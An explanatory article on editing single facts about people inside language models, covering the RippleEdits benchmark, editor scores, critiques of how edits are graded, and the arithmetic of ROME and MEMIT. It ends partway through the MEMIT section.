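# What happens when one fact about a person is changed inside a language model, and what it shows about whether knowledge of people can be separated

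## Facts about people in a language model, and what separable would mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is about people, so a trained model can complete a sentence such as "Marie Curie was born in" without looking anything up. Knowledge editing, also known as model editing, changes one such fact inside a trained model without training it again from the start. Unlearning is more drastic and is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as everything about one person. Whether either can work cleanly depends on how far a model's knowledge of a person can be separated from the rest of its knowledge.

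Some of the demand comes from people about whom models produce falsehoods. Fortune (2025) reported that Arve Hjalmar Holmen filed a complaint against OpenAI after ChatGPT made up a story in which he was a murderer and mixed it with true details such as his home town. The European digital-rights group noyb, which helped him, had already complained in April 2024 about a public figure's wrong date of birth. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. Other people want their data removed rather than corrected. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to everyone else when a developer honours such a request. There is also a safety motive for building systems that know little about humans in the first place. *Thoughts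 on Human Models* gives reasons for caution about advanced AI that relies on models of people.

### How a model comes to hold facts about a person

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains for non-specialists the few parts of a transformer that matter for editing research. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and an unusual surname may be split into several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in the largest. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

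Every layer does two things to the hidden states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write them as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens, so the hidden state at "Keller" can include information from the "Maria" before it. The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the hidden state, W₁ and W₂ are large learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned vectors and σ is a simple non-linear function. Many researchers read this as a lookup table in which W₁ detects patterns in the hidden state (the keys) and W₂ supplies what to add when a pattern is present (the values). Attention and the MLP both add to the hidden state rather than replace it,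 so later layers can still use what an early layer contributed. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

A language model picks up facts about people during training because they help it predict text. This process is hard to study on web text because the test questions may have appeared in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography in fixed wording, the models could recite it but answered almost no questions correctly.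 Accuracy rose sharply when the training text stated the same facts in varied wording and order. With varied text, a person's attributes could also be read from the hidden states at the tokens of their name by an almost linear formula, whereas without it the information was spread across the other words of the biography.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked the same kind of learning during the training of small 8-layer transformers. The models first learned overall statistics, such as which universities are common. Their performance then stopped improving at exactly the level of an ideal model that knows these statistics but nothing about any individual. They learned who had studied where only after this pause. The pause grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, and the attention patterns for recall formed during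 it. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the pause disappeared.

Suppose the prompt is "Maria Keller is a citizen of", where Maria is a fictional Austrian. In the account that Zucchet and colleagues draw from earlier work, attention in the first layer combines the parts of her name at its last token. The MLPs in the next layers respond to the combined name by adding what the model has stored about Maria to the hidden state at that token. Attention in a late layer then selects the part that fits the relation and carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Austria". Maria's birthplace, profession and citizenship therefore all pass through the hidden state at one token, and the MLP matrices that supply them also process every other name. Both points suggest that changing one fact alone will be difficult, though neither rules it out.

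### One edit and its consequences

Researchers who edit language models write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Maria Keller, citizen of, Austria). This is their own notation, and nothing in the model's weights has that form. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that researchers usually test whether a model holds a fact by checking whether it predicts the object for various queries about the subject and relation. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) write in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that, in practice, editing a model means changing its output for a prompt. They treat it as an open question whether a model has one set of beliefs behind its outputs.

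An edit replaces the object of one triple. For example, Maria is an Austrian citizen and a chemist, was born in Graz, and has a brother, Jonas, who is also Austrian. The edit changes her citizenship from Austria to Japan. Adding a second citizenship would be a different operation, which Cohen and colleagues call an injection, and it would have to keep the Austrian triple. Her other facts fall into the following groups.

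| Fact | After the edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country of which she is a citizen | Must change, Vienna to Tokyo | Follows from the new citizenship |
| Citizenship of Jonas's sister | Must change, Austria to Japan | The same fact under another description |
| Holds citizenship of an EU country | Must change, yes to no | Japan is not in the EU |
| Birthplace, profession, brother | Must stay | The edit gives no reason to change them |
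| Jonas's own citizenship | Must stay | Siblings can hold different passports |
| Language she speaks | Unclear | Depends on how she came to be Japanese |
| Country where she lives | Unclear | Likely to shift, but nothing settles it |

More annotation will not resolve the unclear rows. If Maria moved to Osaka at thirty and naturalised, she probably speaks German and Japanese. If the old record was a clerical error and her parents were Japanese diplomats in Graz, her languages could be quite different. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds, and add that a bare triple lacks the source or context a person would use to choose between them. Often the right response is to adjust a probability. Learning that Maria is Japanese should make it more likely that she speaks Japanese, but by how much depends on everything else one believes. Researchers also disagree about which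 facts should change. Cohen and colleagues count the language spoken in Rome among the things that would change if Rome were in France, which is at least debatable. A test that labels such cases either "must change" or "must stay" will mark down a sensible model.

Researchers have four main ways to make the edit.

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on text that states the new fact.
- Locate-then-edit methods (ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are the best known) pick out the layers thought to store the fact and rewrite weights there.
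- Learned editors such as MEND train a second network to work out the weight changes.
- In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone.

When any of these methods fails, the failure may reflect the method more than the model. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor record to a flawed implementation. Barez and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT substantially damaged general capabilities and that newer editors have largely reduced this damage. Results also depend on how an edit is tested. Most earlier tests had the model complete a bare sentence. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied classic editors to recent chat models, asked complex questions in ordinary conversation, and found that the models often did draw the consequences of an edit. Older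 failure rates therefore may not show how knowledge is organised.

### "Ripple effect" means opposite things

Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that a model needs to add, change or delete so that its knowledge fits the world after the edit. A good editing method makes all of these changes. For Maria, they include recording Tokyo as the capital of her country.

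*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "ripple effect", but for damage. Baser and colleagues write the edited model's knowledge as F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF), where F is the original set of facts, ΔF the intended edit and R(ΔF) the unintended changes that come with it. Some of these changes affect the same person, as when Maria's birthplace changes to Osaka. Others affect facts with no visible connection to the edit, which the model represents in a similar way. In this sense, a good editing method keeps the ripple effect close to zero. The paper cites Cohen and colleagues for the term, so a reader who moves between the two papers can easily confuse a good score with a bad one. Borkar and colleagues use the term in another sense, for changes in what a model memorises about some people when a developer adds or removes other people's data.

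A required update is a change to another fact that logically follows from the edit. Spillover is a change to a fact that the edit gives no reason to change. Specificity, or locality, is the share of such facts that stay the same. An editing method can miss a required update and cause spillover in the same edit. For example, after an edit changes Maria's country from Austria to Japan, the model may still give Vienna as her country's capital and wrongly place her birthplace in Japan.

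### Levels and kinds of separation

Whether knowledge of people can be separated is several questions. The narrowest is whether an editor can change one fact about a person without changing the others, for example changing Maria's citizenship but not her connection to Graz. Allen-Zhu and Li's results give evidence both ways. Her attributes are stored together at the tokens of her name, so changing one could affect another. But a nearly linear formula can extract each attribute, which suggests that they are not too mixed to separate.

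It is also unclear whether a model's knowledge of one person can be separated from its knowledge of others. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly corrupted what its MLPs held about the old ones. They used plain fine-tuning on a small model, so the method itself may have caused the damage. The method is less likely to explain what Borkar and colleagues found, because they retrained models without certain people's email addresses instead of editing existing models. The new models gave out other people's addresses that had not been extractable before. However, this test measured verbatim recall, which Zucchet and colleagues distinguish from knowledge, which a model can apply across different wordings.

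The widest separation is between knowledge of individuals and general knowledge. A model separated this way would contain knowledge of chemistry, geography and what a citizen is, but not of any particular person. During the pause in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the model is a small example of this, since it has learned the statistics of the population but nothing about any individual member. The separation is easy there because the biographies are random and there is little else to learn, whereas real text conveys a good deal of history and science through the people who made them. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, made facts about other people easier to extract, even though the others had only one biography each. A model therefore learns at least part of the skill of recalling facts from text about particular people and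 uses it for everyone.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. If the model's facts about Maria are tightly linked, removing all of them could be easier than changing only the one about her passport.

At each level, "separable" can also mean two things. Knowledge is separable in storage if someone can change the parameters that hold it without disturbing the rest, and separable in inference if nobody can work it out from what remains. Allen-Zhu and Li drew most of the attributes in their biographies independently, so a person's birth date gives no clue to her university, even if the two are entangled in the weights. But the city where she works depends on her employer's headquarters, so even if an editor deleted the city without disturbing anything else, someone could still infer it from the employer's name.

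A better editing method can help with storage but not with inference, which depends on how the facts are related in the world. If an edit completely removes Maria's Austrian citizenship, a model that still has her birthplace, her brother's nationality and the location of Graz will probably guess that she is an Austrian citizen. Preventing that guess requires removing more of these facts, and they include general knowledge, such as the location of Graz, as well as facts about Maria, such as her birthplace.

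## Which other facts should change, and how often they do

To grade an edit, we need to know which other facts should change with it and which should not. Earlier tests, such as the widely used CounterFact, covered the edited fact, rewordings of it and some facts about other subjects. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that pairs each edit with questions about related facts. Researchers still report scores on it in 2026.

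Cohen and colleagues treat what a model knows as a graph K of triples (e, r, o), for subject, relation and object. An edit δ changes one triple to (e, r, o*). The edit's ripple effect, R(δ), is the set of all updates to K that it requires, and the size of this set, |R(δ)|, is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because the Colosseum and everything else in the city moves too, while changing Maria Keller's citizenship is mild. Edits to famous people and places tend to be more severe, since more facts depend on them. Nobody can list all of R(δ) for a real model, so the benchmark covers only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

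### Six tests, applied to Maria

- Logical generalization covers relations that obey fixed rules. "Sibling" is symmetric, so (e, sibling, o) entails (o, sibling, e), and "location" is transitive. Citizenship has few rules of this kind, so take a different edit, in which Maria's brother becomes Lukas instead of Jonas. The model should then name Maria as Lukas's sister.
- Compositionality I follows the new object one step further. If (o*, r′, z*) is a fact, the edit makes z* the answer to the two-hop question that starts from e and applies r and then r′. Maria is now a citizen of Japan, so the capital of the country of which she is a citizen is Tokyo.
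- Compositionality II reaches the edited subject from someone else. If (e′, r′, e) is a fact, the question starts from e′ and applies r′ and then r. Jonas's sister is now a citizen of Japan. The question never contains Maria's name.
- Subject aliasing uses another name for the same subject. If Maria publishes as M. A. Keller, then M. A. Keller is a citizen of Japan.
- Preservation applies when a relation can have several objects and the edit adds one. If the edit gives Maria a second citizenship, the model should still list Austria.
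- Relation specificity covers the subject's facts under relations that do not depend on the edited one. Maria was still born in Graz and is still a chemist.

Preservation and relation specificity measure spillover onto other facts about the same person, and the other four tests measure required updates. *ChainEdit* (2025) and *PropMEND* (2025), which propose editors meant to spread an edit to related facts, divide the tests this way. Cohen and colleagues also report an average over all six tests, which is hard to interpret because an editor that changed nothing beyond the edited sentence would score 0 on the four tests of required updates and 100 on the other two, for an average of 33.

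### Building the questions from Wikidata

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triples. Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations, wrote a sentence template for each, and listed by hand which relations depend on which. Their list for "mother", for example, includes "sibling", "aunt" and "uncle". Each listed relation has its own rule for working out the new answer, and these rules produce the logical generalization questions. Relations not on the list produce the relation specificity questions. Whether a change counts as a success or as damage therefore depends on the hand-written list. If the list for citizenship leaves out languages, a model that adds Japanese to Maria's languages loses marks.

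The edits fall into three subsets.

- The recent subset has 2,000 facts that Wikidata's contributors modified within 250 days after July 2022. They are true, and models trained earlier had not seen them.
- The random subset has 1,000 facts about entities from ten bands of popularity, where popularity means the number of triples Wikidata holds about the entity.
- The popular subset has 1,000 facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages ranked among the thousand most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022.

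In the random and popular subsets, the new object makes the fact false. Cohen and colleagues took it from other triples with the same relation, so a capital is replaced with another city and a spouse with another person. In one example, Bill Gates's spouse becomes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman.

The subsets add up to 4,000 edits, but the abstract gives 5,000, and the journal version of March 2024 still contains both figures. It also describes drawing 200 entities from each of the ten bands, which would make 2,000 random edits instead of 1,000 and may explain the difference.

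Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of the questions by hand. In all 200, the kind of answer fitted the relation; for example, none asked for the capital of a person. 98.5% of the questions were grammatical. The check did not cover whether the expected answer follows from the edit.

A question counts only if the edited model gives the new object when asked directly and the unedited model answered the test question correctly. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this filter kept 34% of the questions in the random subset and 76% in the popular one. The filter makes failures easier to interpret, because they no longer reflect ignorance of, say, Japan's capital. However, it also means that different editing methods are tested on different questions.

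### The 2023 results

Cohen and colleagues tested three weight editors (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) on models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They also tested in-context editing, in which the prompt is an instruction to imagine that the new fact is true, followed by the question.

"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" summarises the weight editors' averages as 38 to 66%, though individual averages in its tables run from 38.8 to 71.4%. These averages overstate how well the editors handle related facts. ROME on GPT-J, for example, averaged 48.4% on the popular subset, but that includes about 99% on both subject aliasing and preservation. It averaged 23% on the other four tests: 44.1% on compositionality I, 21.0% on compositionality II, 22.3% on relation specificity and 5.5% on logical generalization. The relation specificity score means that after one edit, GPT-J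 gave wrong answers to more than three quarters of the questions about the same subject that it had answered correctly before and that the edit should not have affected.

ROME's score for logical generalization on GPT-J was 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for famous ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that severity explains the gap, since many more facts depend on a famous person than on an obscure one. The filter may also contribute, because it kept very different shares of the two subsets.

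In-context editing did much better than ROME. On LLaMA-7B it averaged between 81 and 83% on every subset, against 49 to 61% for ROME. In the popular subset it reached 67.6% on compositionality II and 78.0% on relation specificity, against 16.2% and 20.6% for ROME. Both methods started from the same weights, so the model could already combine a new fact with the facts stored in them, and much of ROME's failure must come from the way it writes the new fact. This is good evidence that ROME is a crude tool, but no evidence that the old fact can be removed cleanly, because in-context editing leaves the old fact in the weights.

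In-context editing did not always score highest. With GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, ROME scored slightly higher on the recent subset (71.4% to 69.9%). GPT-3, by far the largest model in the study, scored only 31.0% on logical generalization in the popular subset, well below LLaMA-7B. In a sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA-7B.

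An edit that fails to update a related fact usually still disturbs it. The model tends to abstain, for example by answering "unknown", or to give another wrong answer rather than the old one, such as Vienna for Maria's capital. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and method, and old answers made up at most 32% of the failures in any combination. With ROME on LLaMA-7B, 20.5% of the failures were old answers, 45% were abstentions and 34.5% were other errors.

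### Scores since 2023

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, tested three locate-then-edit methods on 100 single edits from the popular subset. These included AlphaEdit, which restricts each weight change to preserve a large sample of other knowledge, and their own method, SUIT. They do not say which model they used for this test, but their main experiments use three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, used 120 edits from the same subset, which by their count holds 885. Their comparison includes IKE, an in-context editor that adds worked examples to the prompt, and their own method, MEGA, which adjusts hidden states while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the popular subset.

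| Study | Model | Editor | Logical | Comp. I | Comp. II | Alias | Preservation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | ROME | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | In-context | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 100 | 100 | 78.0 |
| Park and colleagues | Not stated | MEMIT | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0 | 13.1 | 7.4 | 22.0 |
| Park and colleagues | Not stated | AlphaEdit | 21.0 | 48.2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 59.7 |
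| Park and colleagues | Not stated | SUIT | 25.7 | 49.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Cao and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | ROME | – | 20 | 4 | 73 | – | 53 |
| Cao and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | IKE | – | 6 | 0 | 5 | – | 86 |
| Cao and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | MEGA | – | 7 | 25 | 64 | – | 33 |

The newer weight editors do less damage to the subject's other facts, but they make barely more of the required updates than ROME did in 2023. Comparing rows from different studies is risky, though. MEMIT scored 13.1% on aliasing in this run but 100% on two other models in 2023, possibly because many of its edits failed this time.

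The poor scores for IKE seem to contradict the 2023 result for in-context editing. On LLaMA2-7B, IKE had the best relation specificity and almost the worst score on everything else, including aliasing, which only requires the model to recognise the subject under another name. This could happen if the prompt makes the model apply the new fact only when the question closely matches the edit. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) again found in-context editing ahead, using 100 edits from RippleEdits and the same subjects for every method. Singh's version retrieves the new fact and places it in the prompt.

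| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | 39.6% | 43.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| ROME | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| No edit | 7.4% | 15.2% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, ROME did no better than leaving the model alone, and AlphaEdit barely did.

High preservation scores deserve little weight because even a perfect score is easy to get. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests 100 popular edits on ordinary models and on diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. Preservation was 100% in every condition, while relation specificity ranged from 41 to 65% for the ordinary models and from 51 to 73% for the diffusion models. The popular subset has only one preservation question for every two edits, and an answer counts as correct if it matches any one of the old objects.

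Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, made 839 popular edits in sequence, which made the test harder because damage could build up. They also made it easier by giving every editor a set of related facts to change or keep along with each edit. On LLaMA3-8B, the nine existing editors scored 54 to 63% on logical generalization and 36 to 59% on relation specificity. The paper's own editor, which coordinates the changes to related facts, reached about 72% on both. These scores are not comparable with those in the tables above, where the editors were not given the related facts.

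Huang and colleagues also counted required updates and spillover separately on GPT-J. AlphaEdit made 66.8% of the required updates, but it also changed 71.2% of the facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. Across five editing methods, the averages were 62.5% for required updates and 64.7% for spillover.

All the models named in the two tables are small, and some are old. These scores may not apply to current systems, since Ye and colleagues found that recent chat models often do infer the consequences of an edit.

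### Is there a right set of changes?

All of these scores require someone to have worked out the right answers. Hase and colleagues argue that for many edits nobody can. In one of their examples, an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots without specifying whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 to pick the possible world most similar to the actual one, but in many cases it is unclear which world that is.

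RippleEdits is prone to this problem because Cohen and colleagues drew most of its false objects at random. If Bill Gates is married to a sixteenth-century noblewoman, either she was born much later or he was born much earlier, so questions about their dates have no settled answer. Another of their examples makes London the capital of France. Under their rule for compositionality I, France's capital would then be in the United Kingdom, because Wikidata places London there. A model that concluded that London must now be in France would get no credit, though its reasoning would be at least as good.

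The right response also depends on what the model believed beforehand, since people with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same news. If a model believed Maria's parents were Japanese diplomats, her new citizenship should barely change its other beliefs about her. A fair grader would have to check those prior beliefs first, and Hase and colleagues know of no earlier work on model editing that does so.

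Hase and colleagues also doubt that a language model has beliefs that an edit could revise. A model learns from text by many authors and may only imitate whichever kind of author fits the prompt. An edit could then change the answer in one kind of text but not in others. Later training for truthful and consistent answers pushes a model towards a single view, but how far is unknown. Even a model with beliefs may never have learned to revise them, because its training data were fixed and it never needed to. However, models sometimes come to rely more on informative sources during fine-tuning, which is some evidence against these doubts.

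So when an edit fails to spread to related facts, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be generally inconsistent, or the model may be imitating many authors at once. Hase and colleagues conclude that this makes failures hard to diagnose. In the 2023 comparison, LLaMA-7B gave most of the expected answers when the new fact was in the prompt, so inconsistency in the model cannot explain all of ROME's failures.

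The lack of context is the easiest of these problems to fix. An editor can give the model the event behind the change instead of a bare triple. For example, the editor could write that Maria moved to Osaka at thirty, learned Japanese and gave up her Austrian passport when she naturalised, which settles where she lives and which languages she speaks. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) tests a similar idea on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Background stories worked clearly better than single facts, especially on questions where the model had to use the new fact elsewhere. Some of that advantage may come from the extra information in a story.

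### A test against an ideal reasoner

To avoid the labelling problem, Hase and colleagues used Wikidata to generate a corpus for which they could calculate the right degree of belief. It has 204 million tokens and covers 100,000 facts, with ten relations. Some facts make others likely without guaranteeing them. For example, a person's school is evidence of her occupation, and her birthplace is evidence of her citizenship. They trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on this corpus until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts.

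They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to serve as the ideal reasoner. For a basic fact, it counts how often the corpus states each object:

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / Σ_j (1 + n_j)

Here n_o is the number of sentences that give object o for subject s and relation r, and the sum runs over all possible objects. For a fact that depends on another, it averages over the possible values of the fact on which it depends:

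P(d) = Σ_u P(d | u) · P(u)

Here d is a possible answer to the dependent ("downstream") question about a person, and u runs over the possible answers to the basic ("upstream") one. P(d | u) comes from how often the two answers occur together across the whole corpus. Suppose an edit moves Maria's birthplace to Osaka, and the ideal reasoner gives Osaka a probability of 0.95 and Graz 0.05. If 90% of people born in Osaka are Japanese citizens and nobody born in Graz is, the probability that Maria is Japanese should be 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The edit counts as a stated amount of extra evidence, either 1,000 more sentences or just enough to raise the new fact's probability to 0.95, so not every edit has to be treated as certain.

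Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a narrow form of fine-tuning that earlier studies had found competitive with ROME. The transformer produced the edited sentence correctly every time, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But among the edits that changed the ideal reasoner's answer to the dependent question, the transformer's agreement with the ideal reasoner fell from 97% before the edit to 1% afterwards. In one case, changing a woman's place of education should have changed her most likely occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician", but the edited model did not make that change. It also did not come to accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it.

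This result is easier to interpret than any score on RippleEdits because the right answers are not in dispute, but it comes from one editing method and a very small model. Even before the edit, the model had not learned what "not", "and" and "or" mean. It may not have learned to infer occupations from schools either, since it could do well in training by memorising both for each person. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

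### Which of the six tests survive

Some consequences of changing a fact are certain. If Jonas is Maria's brother, then Maria must be his sister. Hase and colleagues distinguish the likely consequences in their experiment from the certain ones that Cohen and colleagues set out to test.

The objection does not apply to subject aliasing, which asks about the same person and the same fact. It also does not apply to compositionality II, as long as the edit leaves the link to the subject unchanged. For example, if Maria is now Japanese and is still Jonas's sister, then Jonas's sister is Japanese. Nor does it apply to compositionality I when the edit leaves the new object's own facts unchanged. Tokyo is still the capital of Japan if Maria's citizenship changes, but if an edit makes London the capital of France, it is no longer certain which country London is in.

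The logical generalization rules for symmetric and transitive relations are reliable, but some of the hand-written ones are not. Under one rule, siblings have the same mother, which is false for some half-siblings. Cohen and colleagues also use the sibling and mother relations to illustrate relation specificity, where giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not change his mother. Both can hold in general only if the new sibling's mother changes instead.

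Preservation depends on whether an edit adds an object or replaces one, and a bare triple doesn't specify which. Austria and Japan both restrict dual citizenship, so Maria could lose her Austrian passport even if the edit was meant as an addition. Relation specificity is a sound test for her profession but not for her languages, and the score combines both kinds of question.

But doubtful labels probably explain only a small part of the low relation specificity scores. In-context editing was tested with labels from the same source and scored 78.0% on LLaMA-7B, which suggests that doubtful labels lowered its score by at most about 22 points. ROME scored 79 points below 100%. The filter makes this comparison rough, but the gap is large.

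False edits do not explain the failures either. The facts in the recent subset are true, so only the real world has to be considered. ROME still scored just 15.2% on logical generalization with GPT-J and 16.7% with LLaMA-7B.

Scores are lowest on compositionality II, one of the soundest tests. AlphaEdit, SUIT and MEMIT scored 0% in Park and colleagues' comparison, and ROME and MEMIT scored no more than 4% in Cao and colleagues'. Results for AlphaEdit on MQuAKE, a separate set of multi-hop questions, suggest that scores are low because the questions don't name the edited subject. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), AlphaEdit answered 30 to 58% of the two-hop questions that named the edited subject, and 2 to 12% of those in which the edited subject was the unnamed link between the two hops.

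## How a weight edit writes a new fact, and why it disturbs the same person's other facts

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one matrix in one layer of a model, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit build on it. All three tend to disturb the edited person's other facts, as the low relation specificity scores above show. The arithmetic of the edit explains most of this disturbance.

### Causal tracing

Before editing anything, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looks for the hidden states that a model's recall of a fact depends on. The method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times.

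- In the clean run, the model completes "Maria Keller is a citizen of" as usual, and the researchers record every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of her name. The model loses information about whom the prompt concerns, so the probability of "Austria" falls.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

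The rise in the probability of "Austria" between the corrupted and the restored run is that state's indirect effect.

The main experiment tested 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of an MLP at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring states just before the prediction also had large effects, as expected, because the answer has to be there by then. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs recall the fact at the subject's name, which matches the account of recall given earlier. Researchers dispute whether tracing also shows the best place to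 edit.

### The three steps of ROME

ROME changes only W₂, the second of the two matrices in an MLP, written W below. The vector that W multiplies, σ(W₁h + b₁), is the key k, and the product Wk is the value v. An edit needs a key for Maria, a new value, and a change to W so that it maps that key to the new value.

Meng and colleagues compute the key, k\*, from the person's name, with nothing about citizenship in the input. They put 50 short random texts in front of the name, run the model on each, record the key at the last token of the name, and average the results.

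**The value.** With all weights fixed, an optimiser searches for a vector z that makes the model predict "Japan" when z replaces the MLP's output at the last token of the name. It minimises

L(z) = −log P(Japan | "Maria Keller is a citizen of", z) + KL(P(· | "Maria Keller is a", z) ‖ P(· | "Maria Keller is a"))

with the first term averaged over the random texts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term therefore penalises any change in how the model completes "Maria Keller is a", which helps to preserve her general character, for example that she is a chemist. It checks only that one prompt, so it gives her birthplace no direct protection. The best vector found is v\*.

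**The update.** ROME then sets

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia, that records how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Λ is a column vector that points from the old value towards the new one. Multiplying Λ by the row vector (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ gives a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Adding this matrix to the original one causes the smallest total squared error on what the original already stores, among all changes that satisfy W′k\* = v\*.

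The formula also gives the effect on any other prompt. If its key is k′, its value changes by

W′k′ − Wk′ = s · (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Every prompt receives the same change, scaled by a number s that depends on how similar the prompt's key is to Maria's key, k\*. For k\* itself, s is 1.

### A worked example in two dimensions

These models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at "Keller" is therefore identical in every layer for "Maria Keller is a citizen of" and "Maria Keller was born in", and so is the key. The key differs only when different words come before her name, as in "The birthplace of Maria Keller is".

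The keys for a subject differ little when the prompt is reworded. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between keys in Qwen2.5-7B, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine was 0.88 to 0.92 when a prompt was reworded as a question or an instruction, and about 0.04 between different subjects.

Suppose each key has only two numbers and C is the identity matrix, so s is the cosine for keys of length 1. The keys are (1, 0) for the citizenship prompt, (0.9, 0.44) for the reworded birthplace prompt, and (0.04, 1) for a prompt about a stranger. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let the search return v\* = (−1, 5). The current value for Maria's citizenship is (2, 1), so the edit has to add (−3, 4) to it, and W′ has the rows (−1, 1) and (5, 3).

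| Prompt | Key | Value before | Value after | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's citizenship | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (−1, 5) | 5.0 |
| Maria's birthplace | (0.9, 0.44) | (2.24, 2.22) | (−0.46, 5.82) | 4.5 |
| A stranger's birthplace | (0.04, 1) | (1.08, 3.04) | (0.96, 3.20) | 0.2 |

The prompt about Maria's birthplace receives 90% of the change meant for her citizenship, and the prompt about the stranger's birthplace receives 4%. If the prompt about Maria's birthplace had begun with her name, it would have received the whole change.

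The model will still answer "Graz" from the changed value if adding (−3, 4) doesn't affect how later layers extract the birthplace. But little in ROME's search for v\* favors such a harmless vector, because its loss doesn't measure whether the birthplace is still correct.

In one sample from the ROME paper, an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that he often collaborated with his wife Marie on radiation research. Afterwards it named the surgeon Joseph Lister instead. Meng and colleagues counted this as a success because the text fitted the new profession, but the edit gave no good reason to replace Marie Curie. Their dataset, CounterFact, could not detect such damage because its specificity questions are about other subjects that share the old fact, such as other Austrians in Maria's case. ROME scored 75.4% on those questions in GPT-2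 XL, close to the unedited model's 78.1%.

### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to make thousands at once. It collects the keys of all the edits as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the required changes in value as the columns of R, and computes

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

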